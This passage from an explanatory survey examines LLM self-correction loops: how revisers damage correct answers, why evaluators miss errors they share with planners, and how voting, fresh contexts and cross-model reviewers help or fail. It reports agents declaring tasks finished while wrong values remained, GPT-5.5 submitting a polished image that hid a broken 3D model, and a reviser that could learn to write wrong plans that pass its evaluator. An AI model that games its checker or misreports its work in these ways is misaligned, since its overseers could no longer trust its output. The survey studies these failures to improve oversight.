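One of these problems involved a charge for every 10 minutes. The first solution correctly counted 15 intervals in 150 minutes and reached $75, but only four of the evaluator's eight votes approved it. The reviser's copy of the problem had "every 17 minutes", so it worked competently from the wrong interval and reached $40, which six of the eight votes approved. Across 500 problems in this test, the reviser turned a right answer into a wrong one at some point in 55% of cases, and a majority of votes approved 24% of those revisions.

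The table below gives the repair and damage rates from the first revision in seven of the study's settings. The prediction column comes from applying the two-state equation five times with those rates.

| Model and task | α | β | Valid at first | Predicted after five revisions | Measured after five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, ordinary prompt | 0.423 | 0.020 | 74.0% | 94% | 87.5% |
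| Qwen 3B, altered problem | 0.320 | 0.786 | 70.0% | 29% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 7B, altered problem | 0.000 | 0.909 | 87.5% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Mistral 7B, altered problem | 0.014 | 0.862 | 50.7% | 2% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, altered problem | 0.051 | 0.938 | 80.3% | 5% | 5.7% |
| Qwen 7B, harder mathematics | 0.020 | 0.617 | 79.8% | 4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 7B, single tool calls | 0.147 | 0.615 | 81.2% | 19% | 37.2% |

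The equation correctly predicts whether validity rises or falls in every row, but its predictions of final validity are often wrong. In an eighth setting, with several tool calls in a row, validity stayed roughly flat because the reviser rarely repaired or damaged anything.

Wu and colleagues conclude that harmful repair is the rule under stress, which is fair only with that qualification. The collapses on grade-school mathematics came from small models with a deliberately mismatched prompt, and the reviser had to rewrite even answers that the evaluator had approved. When the loop instead stopped once a majority of votes approved an answer, the three-billion-parameter model scored 69.0%, almost the same as its 70.0% without revision.

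The researchers also replaced the evaluator with a much more accurate one, but five forced revisions still reduced validity from 72.7% to 9.7%. They take this as evidence that a good evaluator cannot remove the risk of damage. However, answers went to the reviser regardless of the evaluator's verdict, so a better evaluator could not have protected the correct ones.

### Why repair and damage rates change

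In the ordinary Qwen loop, the share of wrong answers that the reviser repaired fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth. Wu and colleagues suggest that the easier errors were repaired first. The repair rate can fall this way even if the reviser doesn't change. Suppose that, in each round, half of 100 wrong plans have a 60% chance of repair and the other half have none. The first revision repairs 30 of the 100 (30%), the second repairs 12 of the remaining 70 (17%), and the third repairs about 5 of the remaining 58 (8%).

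The same reasoning applies when revisions make correct answers wrong. If the first revision spoils most of the fragile correct answers, the remaining ones may be much harder to spoil. That would explain why the harder mathematics and single tool calls ended well above the prediction.

How fast the repair rate falls depends on the kinds of errors the planner makes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model levelled off after one round with 20% of its errors corrected, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving through the third round, reaching 68% and 61%. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Slips in calculation made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and a model can often fix such a slip by checking again, whereas a faulty approach is harder to fix.

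However, the repair rate does not always fall. Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained a reviser that repaired about a fifth of the remaining wrong plans in each of its three rounds, perhaps because each critique identified the cause of the latest failure.

Repairs can also last. *BiVerify* (2026) traced individual answers through a self-correction system for mathematics. Of 288 wrong answers that became right at some point, 261 were still right at the end. Later revisions undid the other 27, about 9%. Another 16 answers started right, became wrong and then recovered. Comparing only first and last answers would have shown no change in these 16 answers or in the 27 whose repairs were undone.

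The material a reviser reads can also affect how often it breaks correct work. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. With the same programs, instructions and tests, it broke 28 when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral. A measured damage rate therefore depends on the prompt and the set of tasks as much as on the model.

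Reitich also tested whether rates from two successive operations could predict their combined result. One pair of rates for a mixed set of problems overestimated final accuracy on small systems of equations by 12 percentage points. Rates measured on that kind of problem overestimated it by only 1.7 points. A team that wants to forecast its loop's behavior should therefore measure the rates separately for each kind of task and check the forecast against complete runs.

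### Can acceptance rise while validity falls?

Wu and colleagues warn that the share of plans an evaluator accepts can keep rising after the share of valid plans has started to fall. This would be dangerous because a team usually sees only the acceptances. But according to their own equations, an inaccurate evaluator is not enough to cause this divergence.

Let *f* be the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. When the evaluator judges every plan in a round, the share it accepts is

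*A* = *Q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *Q*)*f* = *f* + (1 − *f* − *r*)*Q*

An evaluator is better than chance if it accepts valid plans more often than wrong ones. This means 1 − *f* − *r* is positive, where *f* is the share of wrong plans it accepts and *r* is the share of valid plans it rejects. If *f* and *r* are also fixed, the acceptance rate *A* rises and falls with the share of plans that are valid, *Q*. With *f* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1, a fall in validity from 80% to 60% reduces acceptance from 76% to 62%.

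A poor evaluator makes the fall in validity hard to see. The Llama 3 evaluator in the study accepted about 39% of valid answers and 36% of wrong ones. At those rates, the fall in validity from 80.3% to 5.7% would have reduced acceptance only from about 38% to 36%. In a modest sample, chance could easily hide a change that small or turn it into a small rise, but it could not produce a steady rise over many rounds.

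Acceptance can rise while validity falls only if the evaluator's error rates change. Suppose the share of valid plans falls from 80% to 60%, and the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong plans that the evaluator accepts, rises from 20% to 60%. If the evaluator still accepts 90% of valid plans, then out of 100 plans it accepts 54 of the 60 valid ones and 24 of the 40 wrong ones, so acceptance rises from 76% to 78%. Acceptance would rise with any false acceptance rate above 55%. This could happen, for example, if the reviser adapts to the evaluator and learns to write wrong plans that look right.

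There is evidence that evaluators' error rates drift, but the known drift is towards rejecting correct answers. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models became increasingly unable to recognise the correct answers that remained in a correction loop. This may be partly because correct answers that are easy to recognise leave the loop first. More false rejections reduce acceptance, so this drift alone would not create the misleading rise that Wu and colleagues describe. In their $75 problem, votes did rise as the answer got worse, but this can happen to a single answer by chance even when the evaluator's error rates are fixed.

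A running total of accepted plans can also mislead even without drift. In the 100-plan example, the evaluator has accepted 55 plans after one round, 75 after two and 86 after three, while the share of accepted plans that are valid falls from 82% to 79% to 78%. The number of valid plans still rises each round, but a team that watched only the total would not notice that the accepted plans were getting less reliable.

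### Errors along a plan

Errors also accumulate within a single plan, because a longer plan has more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and any error ruins the plan, a plan of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time.

If an evaluator catches 70% of the errors and gets each one fixed before the next step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.3%, and a 100-step plan succeeds 0.997¹⁰⁰ = 74% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right. For a success rate of 50%, this is about 69 steps without the evaluator and 231 with it.

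That calculation assumes the evaluator's false alarms never cause the reviser to spoil a correct step. Since 99 steps in 100 are correct, even rare damage matters. If the reviser spoiled 0.2% of correct steps, the plan's success rate would be about 61% instead of 74%. At 0.7%, it would be about 37%, almost the same as without an evaluator. The break-even condition for whole plans also applies to individual steps, with a multiplier of 99.

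The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at any other. If 100 plans of 100 steps each contain 100 errors in total, the success rate per step is 99% however those errors are distributed. If every plan contains exactly one error, none succeeds. If ten plans contain ten errors each, the other 90 succeed. If the errors are scattered at random, about 37 succeed. The success rate per step therefore doesn't determine how many plans succeed, so an experimenter has to test complete plans.

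The 74% figure also assumes that the evaluator has the same 70% chance of catching each error, which is false if the evaluator shares the planner's blind spots.

Agents can also recover from some errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent searching for a flight that clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem on the next step and reopened the airline's page three steps later to resume the search. The formula *p*ⁿ would count this run as a failure at the first wrong click, so it underestimates the success rate of agents that can notice and undo their mistakes. It remains appropriate where one wrong action is irreversible.

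### When past errors stay in view

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the success rate per step stays constant, using a task that required no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn, it received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by the 15th turn, even the best Qwen or Gemma model tested, which had 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

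The decline came partly from the length of the conversation and partly from the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of past errors rose. Even very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect after 100 turns with a correct history, did worse when the history contained errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a series of mistakes with more mistakes.

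Self-conditioning cannot reduce the chance of an error-free plan, because it begins only after the first error. It matters for revision loops because it adds errors that the evaluator has to find. If an evaluator has a 70% chance of catching each error independently, it has only a 34% chance of catching all the errors in a plan with three. Self-conditioning may also affect the reviser, since its prompt often contains the failed plan. That may be one reason small code models sometimes did worse after seeing their failed programs than when they started over.

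The effect disappeared in Qwen models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every previous answer was wrong, and they did not refer back to those answers in their written reasoning. Most leading models now reason this way, so the original result needs a new test before it is applied to them.

Sinha and colleagues also asked models to recheck the running total on every turn. This helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner, and accuracy then dropped sharply. The Qwen reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but that is possible only when the latest result contains everything the next step needs, as the running total does in this task.

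Keeping a running total is much simpler than most agents' work, so the researchers did a rough check on realistic tasks by reading descriptions of failed agent runs. They judged that a similar pattern appeared in about 20% of failures on a general assistant benchmark, 33% on an online shopping benchmark and 48% in a simulated household. These judgements are subjective, because an agent that repeats a mistake may not know what else to do.

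A follow-up from October 2026, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored three parts of each step separately: recognising codes the model had seen before, processing the current record and keeping a count. For each part, it measured the chance of a first error at a given step. Errors in recognising repeated codes became more common in longer runs, while processing stayed about the same and the count was always right. When irrelevant text came before each step, the count failed in every run, but processing was much less affected. A single error rate per step would hide these differences, and an evaluator that checked only the current record would miss the errors in recognising codes and counting.

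Removing past errors from an agent's history to prevent new ones can backfire. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) show when this happens. In November 2026 they took 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent had stored a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued each task from that point, with different versions of the history.

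| Change to the history, with the wrong value still stored | Remaining entries correct |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had stored the correct value | 44% |
| Added note with no useful information | 51% |
| Added note describing the error and giving the correct value | 66% |

The rewritten history and the truthful note both contained the correct value, but only the note helped. The rewritten history made it look as though the agent had nothing left to fix. The two versions also differed in other ways, such as whether the value appeared in a user's message or in the agent's own action, so honesty may not explain the whole difference.

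In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied both whether an action had worked and whether the history reported that it had. The agents worked in simulated everyday applications, and the action was meant to change a database. When the change had not taken effect, agents completed 28% of tasks if the history falsely reported success, compared with 45% if it correctly reported failure. When the change had taken effect, they completed 49% with a correct report of success, compared with 38% with a false report of failure.

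This result is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding. In their task, the previous answer was the only record of the total, so correcting the history also corrected the state the model continued from. Similarly, a reviser can safely work from a clean copy of a plan that exists only as text. But once an agent has executed part of a plan, its history has to match what it has changed. If it has booked the wrong hotel, the reviser needs to know about the booking to cancel it.

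Agents also leave such errors behind when researchers don't interfere. In the runs that supplied the 319 tasks, agents declared their work finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases a wrong value was still in place after the environment had confirmed storing it. The confirmation meant only that the action had gone through, but an evaluator could easily mistake it for evidence that the action was right.

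## What happens when the evaluator misses the same errors as the planner?

An evaluator makes a planner more reliable only if it rejects the planner's wrong plans, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does. Suppose a planner writes 80 valid plans and 20 wrong ones. An evaluator that accepts every plan is right 80% of the time but catches no errors. Two evaluators that each judge 90 plans correctly can also differ in how many errors they catch. If one rejects all 20 wrong plans and 10 valid ones, every plan it accepts is valid. If the other accepts all 80 valid plans and 10 wrong ones, one in nine of the plans it accepts is wrong.

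The number to measure is the conditional false acceptance rate, P(accept | wrong), the share of the planner's own wrong plans that the evaluator accepts. A rate measured on another model's mistakes or on deliberately inserted errors can be much lower, because this planner may rarely make those errors. To estimate the rate, a team can collect plans from the planner, have a person or an exact checker find the wrong ones, and count how many of those the evaluator accepts. This takes a fairly large sample. In a test with 30 wrong plans, an evaluator that accepts 5% of wrong plans has a 21% chance of rejecting all 30 and appearing perfect.

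### Why five approvals can be worth no more than one

Suppose 50 plans are wrong, and 20 of them contain a kind of error that the evaluator never detects, such as moving a block that has another block on top of it. The evaluator catches the errors in the other 30, so its false acceptance rate is 20 in 50, or 40%. If a team asks for five verdicts on each plan and requires all five to be approvals, the same 20 wrong plans still pass, because the evaluator misses their errors every time. A team that knew only the 40% rate and treated the verdicts as independent would expect each wrong plan to pass with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, which works out to an average of about 0.5 wrong plans passing out of 50.

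Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. The middle column below assumes the evaluator accepts the 20 difficult plans 85% of the time and the other 30 plans 10% of the time, which again averages 40%.

| Approvals required | Wrong plans left if votes are independent | If the evaluator often misses 20 of them | If it always misses 20 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 14.8 | 20 |
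| 3 | 3.2 | 12.3 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 20 |

If the evaluator accepts wrong plan *i* with probability *f*ᵢ, requiring *k* approvals leaves an average of Σ *f*ᵢᵏ wrong plans. For a given average rate, that sum is smallest when every *f*ᵢ is the same, so any difference between plans makes extra votes less useful than the average rate suggests. Requiring more approvals also rejects more valid plans. If the evaluator rejects 10% of valid plans at random, requiring five approvals rejects 41% of them (1 − 0.9⁵).

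Voting can still help. It raised accuracy in the Blocksworld tests by Bohnet and colleagues, so some of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors must have varied from one reading to the next. A team can check whether its own evaluator's errors vary by running it five times on the same known wrong plans. If different plans pass each time, more votes will catch them. If the same plans always pass, more votes won't help. More rounds won't help either, because an accepted plan leaves the loop.

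### Four reasons for missing the same error

| Cause | Example with blocks | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Neither model knows that a covered block cannot move | A simulator, or a model that knows the rule |
| Shared context or assumptions | The planner's notes wrongly put yellow on the table, and the evaluator relies on them | An evaluator that works out the state for itself |
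| Preference for its own output | The evaluator favours a plan because it resembles what it would have written | An evaluator that did not write the plan |
| Misread specification | The user wants the first block named at the bottom, but both models put it on top | A question to the user |

These causes can overlap, and most experiments cannot fully separate them. Telling them apart matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a fresh prompt removes the planner's notes but doesn't teach the model a rule it doesn't know.

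### Errors beyond the model's knowledge

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested whether a model is worse at judging the problems that it cannot fix. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard prompts, including software and mathematics problems, and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each answer in four ways: swapping a cause with its effect, removing an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. Their example of a missing detail is a database command that should delete inactive accounts but, without its condition, deletes every account.

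Two models then revised the damaged answers, once without and once with a message explaining the fix. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the faults without the message and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, repaired 42.7% without it and 77.9% with it. A stronger model judged whether each fault was gone, but it was given the correct fix, and its judgments agreed well with those of human reviewers.

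The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash's judgement on 574 pairs of Qwen's revisions. In each pair, the revision written with the message had repaired the fault and the other had not. Asked to pick the better answer without reading the message, Gemini chose the repaired one 87.7% of the time for faults it could repair unaided, and 72.2% of the time for faults it had needed the message to repair.

This is a problem for self-critique, because the errors left in a model's own plan are disproportionately ones it could not avoid. But 72.2% is still far from a complete failure to notice them. Some faults may also be hard for any model to repair or notice, in which case the drop would reflect difficulty rather than a weakness particular to Gemini 3 Flash. The study's main judge, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the repaired answer in 80.9% of Qwen's pairs but in only 54.6% of the 205 such pairs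 that Gemini 3 Flash produced. This result fits either explanation, since the two Gemini models are related and may share weaknesses. Having an unrelated model of similar strength judge the same pairs would help distinguish the two explanations.

Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the missed errors either. In a separate check, a judge compared the damaged answers with the originals and picked the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of damage. Those pairs differed in little except the fault, whereas the revisions differed in many other ways, including style, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge favoured stylistic changes. An evaluator can therefore miss an error that it would recognise in isolation, which is a reason to show it a small edit to a plan instead of a complete rewrite.

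Asking a model to imagine the result of an action does not give it knowledge it lacks. In November 2026, *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen) studied 1,590 decisions in a text-based household simulation. Each decision offered four actions, one of which was impossible. A model rated every action from 1 to 9, and a conventional planner determined which was best. The researchers changed only the note the model read beside each action.

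| Note beside each action | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 27 billion | Gemma, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction of the result | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The same prediction, after the environment corrects whether the action works | 72.8% | 87.5% | 87.6% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

In one decision, the agent was standing at a bin and had just seen the CD it needed inside. Without any notes, Llama rated picking up the CD highest. It then predicted that going to the bin, where it already was, would reveal the CD, and rated that move highest instead. The move actually did nothing.

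Llama predicted success for 86% of the actions that could not be carried out. Qwen and Gemma did so for only 25% and 27%, but they predicted failure more often when the warning was least needed. They predicted it in more than 80% of the decisions where they had already rated the impossible action lowest, and in only 62% of the others. With Qwen's predictions as notes, Llama was right 72.6% of the time, 5 percentage points more than without notes. This is consistent with Llama lacking information that Qwen had. Gemma, which already had about as much information as Qwen, did not improve with Qwen's predictions.

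A model's own predictions helped over whole games. Qwen completed 81.3% of 134 games without notes, 90.3% with notes of its own predictions, and 88.8% with notes of the true results. With notes that only repeated what the agent had already seen at each location, it completed 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions worked mainly as reminders of facts in a long history. Some self-critique may work the same way, in which case it would remind a planner of facts it had lost track of but wouldn't supply facts it never had.

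### When agreement comes from a shared mistake

A model that applies the same mistaken idea as planner and as evaluator will agree with itself. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured such agreement in ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model had to produce something with a stated property and then judge whether it had succeeded. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new version.

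The researchers compared these results with a set of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. They estimated that a model with perfect self-agreement has about three times the odds of repeating a mistake as an equally accurate model whose self-agreement is no better than chance.

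That estimate is uncertain because it comes from only ten models, and the study was observational. Individual models were also not significantly more likely to repeat mistakes involving the medical concepts on which they agreed with themselves unusually often, so the result is weak evidence that specific misunderstandings carry over from one role to the other. Part of the link may come from a general readiness to approve, since the link weakened a lot when the researchers left out a test in which models judged their own incomplete explanations.

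Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat high agreement with the planner as proof that an evaluator works, since an evaluator that approves every plan agrees with the planner perfectly.

### Errors that the evaluator takes from its context

A capable evaluator can adopt an error from what it reads. Chen and Chen also reversed the true results in some notes, so that successful actions appeared to fail and failed ones appeared to succeed. With these notes, the share of Qwen's choices that could not be carried out rose from 3.7% to 12.4%. Llama's over-optimistic predictions had a similar but milder effect, lowering Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points and Gemma's by 2.5. Both larger models did better with no notes. This suggests that a strong evaluator should not automatically receive a weaker planner's predictions of what its plan will do.

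An evaluator may also see only what the planner presents. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design for which GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was meant to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator that saw only the picture could easily have approved the work. The Center built an automated judge that opens the actual files in the applications a client would use, but the Center still considers human judges necessary.

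Whether a model corrects an error can depend on where the error appears in the conversation. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In one simple case, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it was in the user's message but not when it was in the model's own reply. Since the model could correct the error in the user's message, lack of knowledge cannot explain why it failed to do so in its own reply.

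Tsui defines the size of this blind spot as

1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that did not reason before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the lack of corrections in most ordinary training examples. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

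The 64.5% figure does not give the false acceptance rate of an evaluator in a revision loop. Tsui did not ask the models to review anything, whereas an evaluator is asked to review a plan that is usually presented as outside text. The figure also comes from planted errors. When Tsui collected errors that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A fresh prompt is easy to set up and worth using, but models apparently still miss most of their natural errors when given one. Models that reason at length showed little or no blind spot, so the effect probably matters less for current systems.

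### Do models favour their own work?

*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) tests how well models find errors in step-by-step reasoning about sound recordings, such as a claim that a dog barked when none did. It contains 3,872 pieces of reasoning from six models, with every step labelled right or wrong. Each of the six looked for errors in its own reasoning and in that of the others. Four were worse at finding errors in their own reasoning, and the gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, the two strongest open models in the test. The other two, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, were better at finding their own errors.

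This pattern could arise without favouritism, because a strong model makes fewer easy mistakes and the ones that remain in its reasoning may be harder for anyone to find. Suppose model A accepts 40% of its own wrong plans and 20% of model B's. If B also accepts 40% of A's wrong plans and 20% of its own, then A's errors are harder to spot. If B accepts only 20% of A's wrong plans, then A has particular trouble spotting its own errors. Zhao and colleagues compare one evaluator across different authors, so the gap they report cannot separate these cases.

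Don-Yehiya and colleagues came closer to the comparison needed by having two evaluators judge the same revisions. On Qwen3-8B's revisions, Qwen3-8B chose the repaired answer 67.6% of the time, against 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini 3.1 Pro is a far stronger model and would be expected to do better. On Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, where the difference in ability was smaller, Gemini 3 Flash scored 54.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.6%. Gemini 3 Flash therefore judged its own work about as well as the stronger model did, although both did badly.

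Newer and more capable models still have this problem. In a study of 20 models, Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability does not reduce a model's preference for its own output and can increase it (reported in Tech Times, *When AI Grades AI*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI grades models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standard expected of employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Hong (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports results for six models. None met the standard, and models preferred their own output to better human work.

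A model might make that choice because it cannot tell which work is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of research proposals on AI safety, all written with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Fable 5 matched the choices of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The model had no human-written proposals to undervalue, so poor judgement alone can produce a result not far above chance.

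A preference for AI-written work can be correct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a Harvard working paper in which an AI judge usually rated AI-written reviews of research papers above reviews by well-paid experts. Former journal editors, who did not know who had written each review, usually agreed. An experimenter needs some independent evidence of which work is better to establish that a judge is biased.

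### Different models, similar mistakes

Two models can make the same errors even if neither has seen the other's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on harder questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

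Models from the same company shared slightly more errors, but the increase with accuracy was larger. On the first set of questions, a shared developer added about 2 percentage points to the rate of matching errors, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added between 5 and 6. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

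These matches turn directly into false acceptances if the evaluator approves an answer whenever it would have given the same one:

P(accept | planner wrong) = P(evaluator wrong | planner wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)

Suppose the evaluator is wrong on half of the questions the planner gets wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the evaluator accepts 30% of the planner's wrong answers. If they matched only by chance, it would accept about 17%. When Kim and colleagues used some of their models as judges, each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. It also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their answers wrong on questions it could not answer correctly itself.

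Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that takes accuracy into account. Two good models agree often just because both are usually right. The measure, called CAPA, therefore compares the agreement observed with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

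For example, take two models that are each 90% accurate on questions with three wrong options. By chance, they would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, κ is 0.087 / 0.187, or about 0.46. Independent models score 0 and identical ones 1. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not just their final choices.)

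Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the relationship remained for all nine after the researchers controlled for each model's true accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so a team that relied on this judge would have picked the worse model.

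Across 130 models, similarity increased with capability, even between models from different developers. If that trend has continued, choosing an evaluator from another company does not by itself make its errors independent of the planner's, though only trials of such pairs can show how much it helps. Both studies used models released by early 2025. They also relied largely on questions with fixed options, so the 60% figure should not be applied to plans. Two models are unlikely to write the same wrong 30-step plan, but an evaluator can still overlook the covered block in a plan it didn't write.

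### When both models misread the request

Suppose a user asks for a tower of "red, blue and yellow" and wants red at the bottom. The planner and the evaluator both interpret the list as running from top to bottom. The plan is legal, the simulator runs it to the end, and the evaluator approves it in every vote. If someone used the same interpretation to write the formal goal, even VAL would accept the plan.

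An error that both the planner and the evaluator miss is very hard to detect. In the $75 problem from Wu and colleagues, the evaluator could have caught the reviser's mistake because it still had the original wording. If it had read the altered version instead, $40 would have been the right answer to the question it read.

Judges with different designs can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a separate kind of judge, on grading work against written criteria. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they used more reasoning. The judges tended to give lower grades than human graders did. The paper's data could not distinguish between several possible explanations, including overly literal reading, unwritten conventions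 that the human graders followed, similar training, and disagreement among the human graders.

If both models miss an error because it breaks an unwritten convention, a stronger evaluator may only apply the written instructions more consistently. A team could instead have the evaluator write its own interpretation of the request before it receives the plan, then compare that with the planner's interpretation. A difference would reveal an ambiguity to raise with the user. The comparison would not catch an error that both interpretations share, so for an important task the user should read the interpretation too.

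### Evaluators that reject too much

A team worried about missed errors may make its evaluator more suspicious. Chen and Chen tried a version of this by having models check whether each action's preconditions held before predicting its result. The share of impossible actions that Llama predicted would succeed fell from 86% to 32%. But Llama now also predicted failure for a quarter of the actions that would have worked, and its accuracy was 67.2%, about the same as the 67.7% it achieved with no notes. The larger models also got better at recognising impossible actions, with Gemma's error rate on them falling from 27% to 3%. Yet compared with having no notes, Qwen's accuracy rose by only 1.3 points and Gemma's did not improve.

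Some models are too hard on their own work even when they aren't told to be strict, as GPT-4 was in Mystery Blocksworld. In a few of the tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig, models rejected what they had just produced more often than chance would predict. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of something, listed attributes such as being clearly marked and strategically important, and then denied that its example had all of them. The same model can therefore be too lenient or too harsh on its own work, depending on the task, and telling it to be stricter will make the harshness worse.

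## Does an evaluator built on a different model catch more?

If a model overlooks its own kinds of mistakes, one remedy is to have another company's model evaluate its plans. GitHub's command-line coding tool includes such an evaluator, Rubber Duck, which runs on a different family of models from the agent doing the work and can criticise a plan before the agent acts on it. In a trial on SWE-Bench Pro, GitHub had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 review the work of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On long problems that spanned at least three files, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. In one case, GPT-5.4 found that a proposed scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs.

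GitHub compared this pair only with models working alone, so the trial doesn't show why the pair did better. A new evaluator often changes three things at once, and each needs its own comparison.

| Change | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Fresh context | The same model reviews a plan in the conversation that produced it and in a new one |
| Different model | Two equally capable models review the same plans, which one of them wrote |
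| More capable model | A weaker and a stronger model review the same plans, which neither of them wrote |

Having a second copy of Sonnet review the first would have shown how much of the gain required GPT-5.4. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also distinguishes a middle case, in which the planner and evaluator are different models from one family, such as a small and a large Llama. The evaluator then differs from the planner in capability but probably shares much of its training.

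### What each change contributes

A fresh context might help even if the evaluator is the planner's own model. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons. The evaluator has a finished result to examine and can concentrate on one claim at a time, looking up a source or redoing a calculation. The planner had the tools to do these checks but may not have done them. If there are several attempts at the task, the evaluator can also investigate where they disagree.

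The one direct comparison here found only a small benefit from checking work in a fresh session. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, plant five errors in each, and then look for them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work. That difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the fresh session saw only the finished work, while the original session also knew the request.

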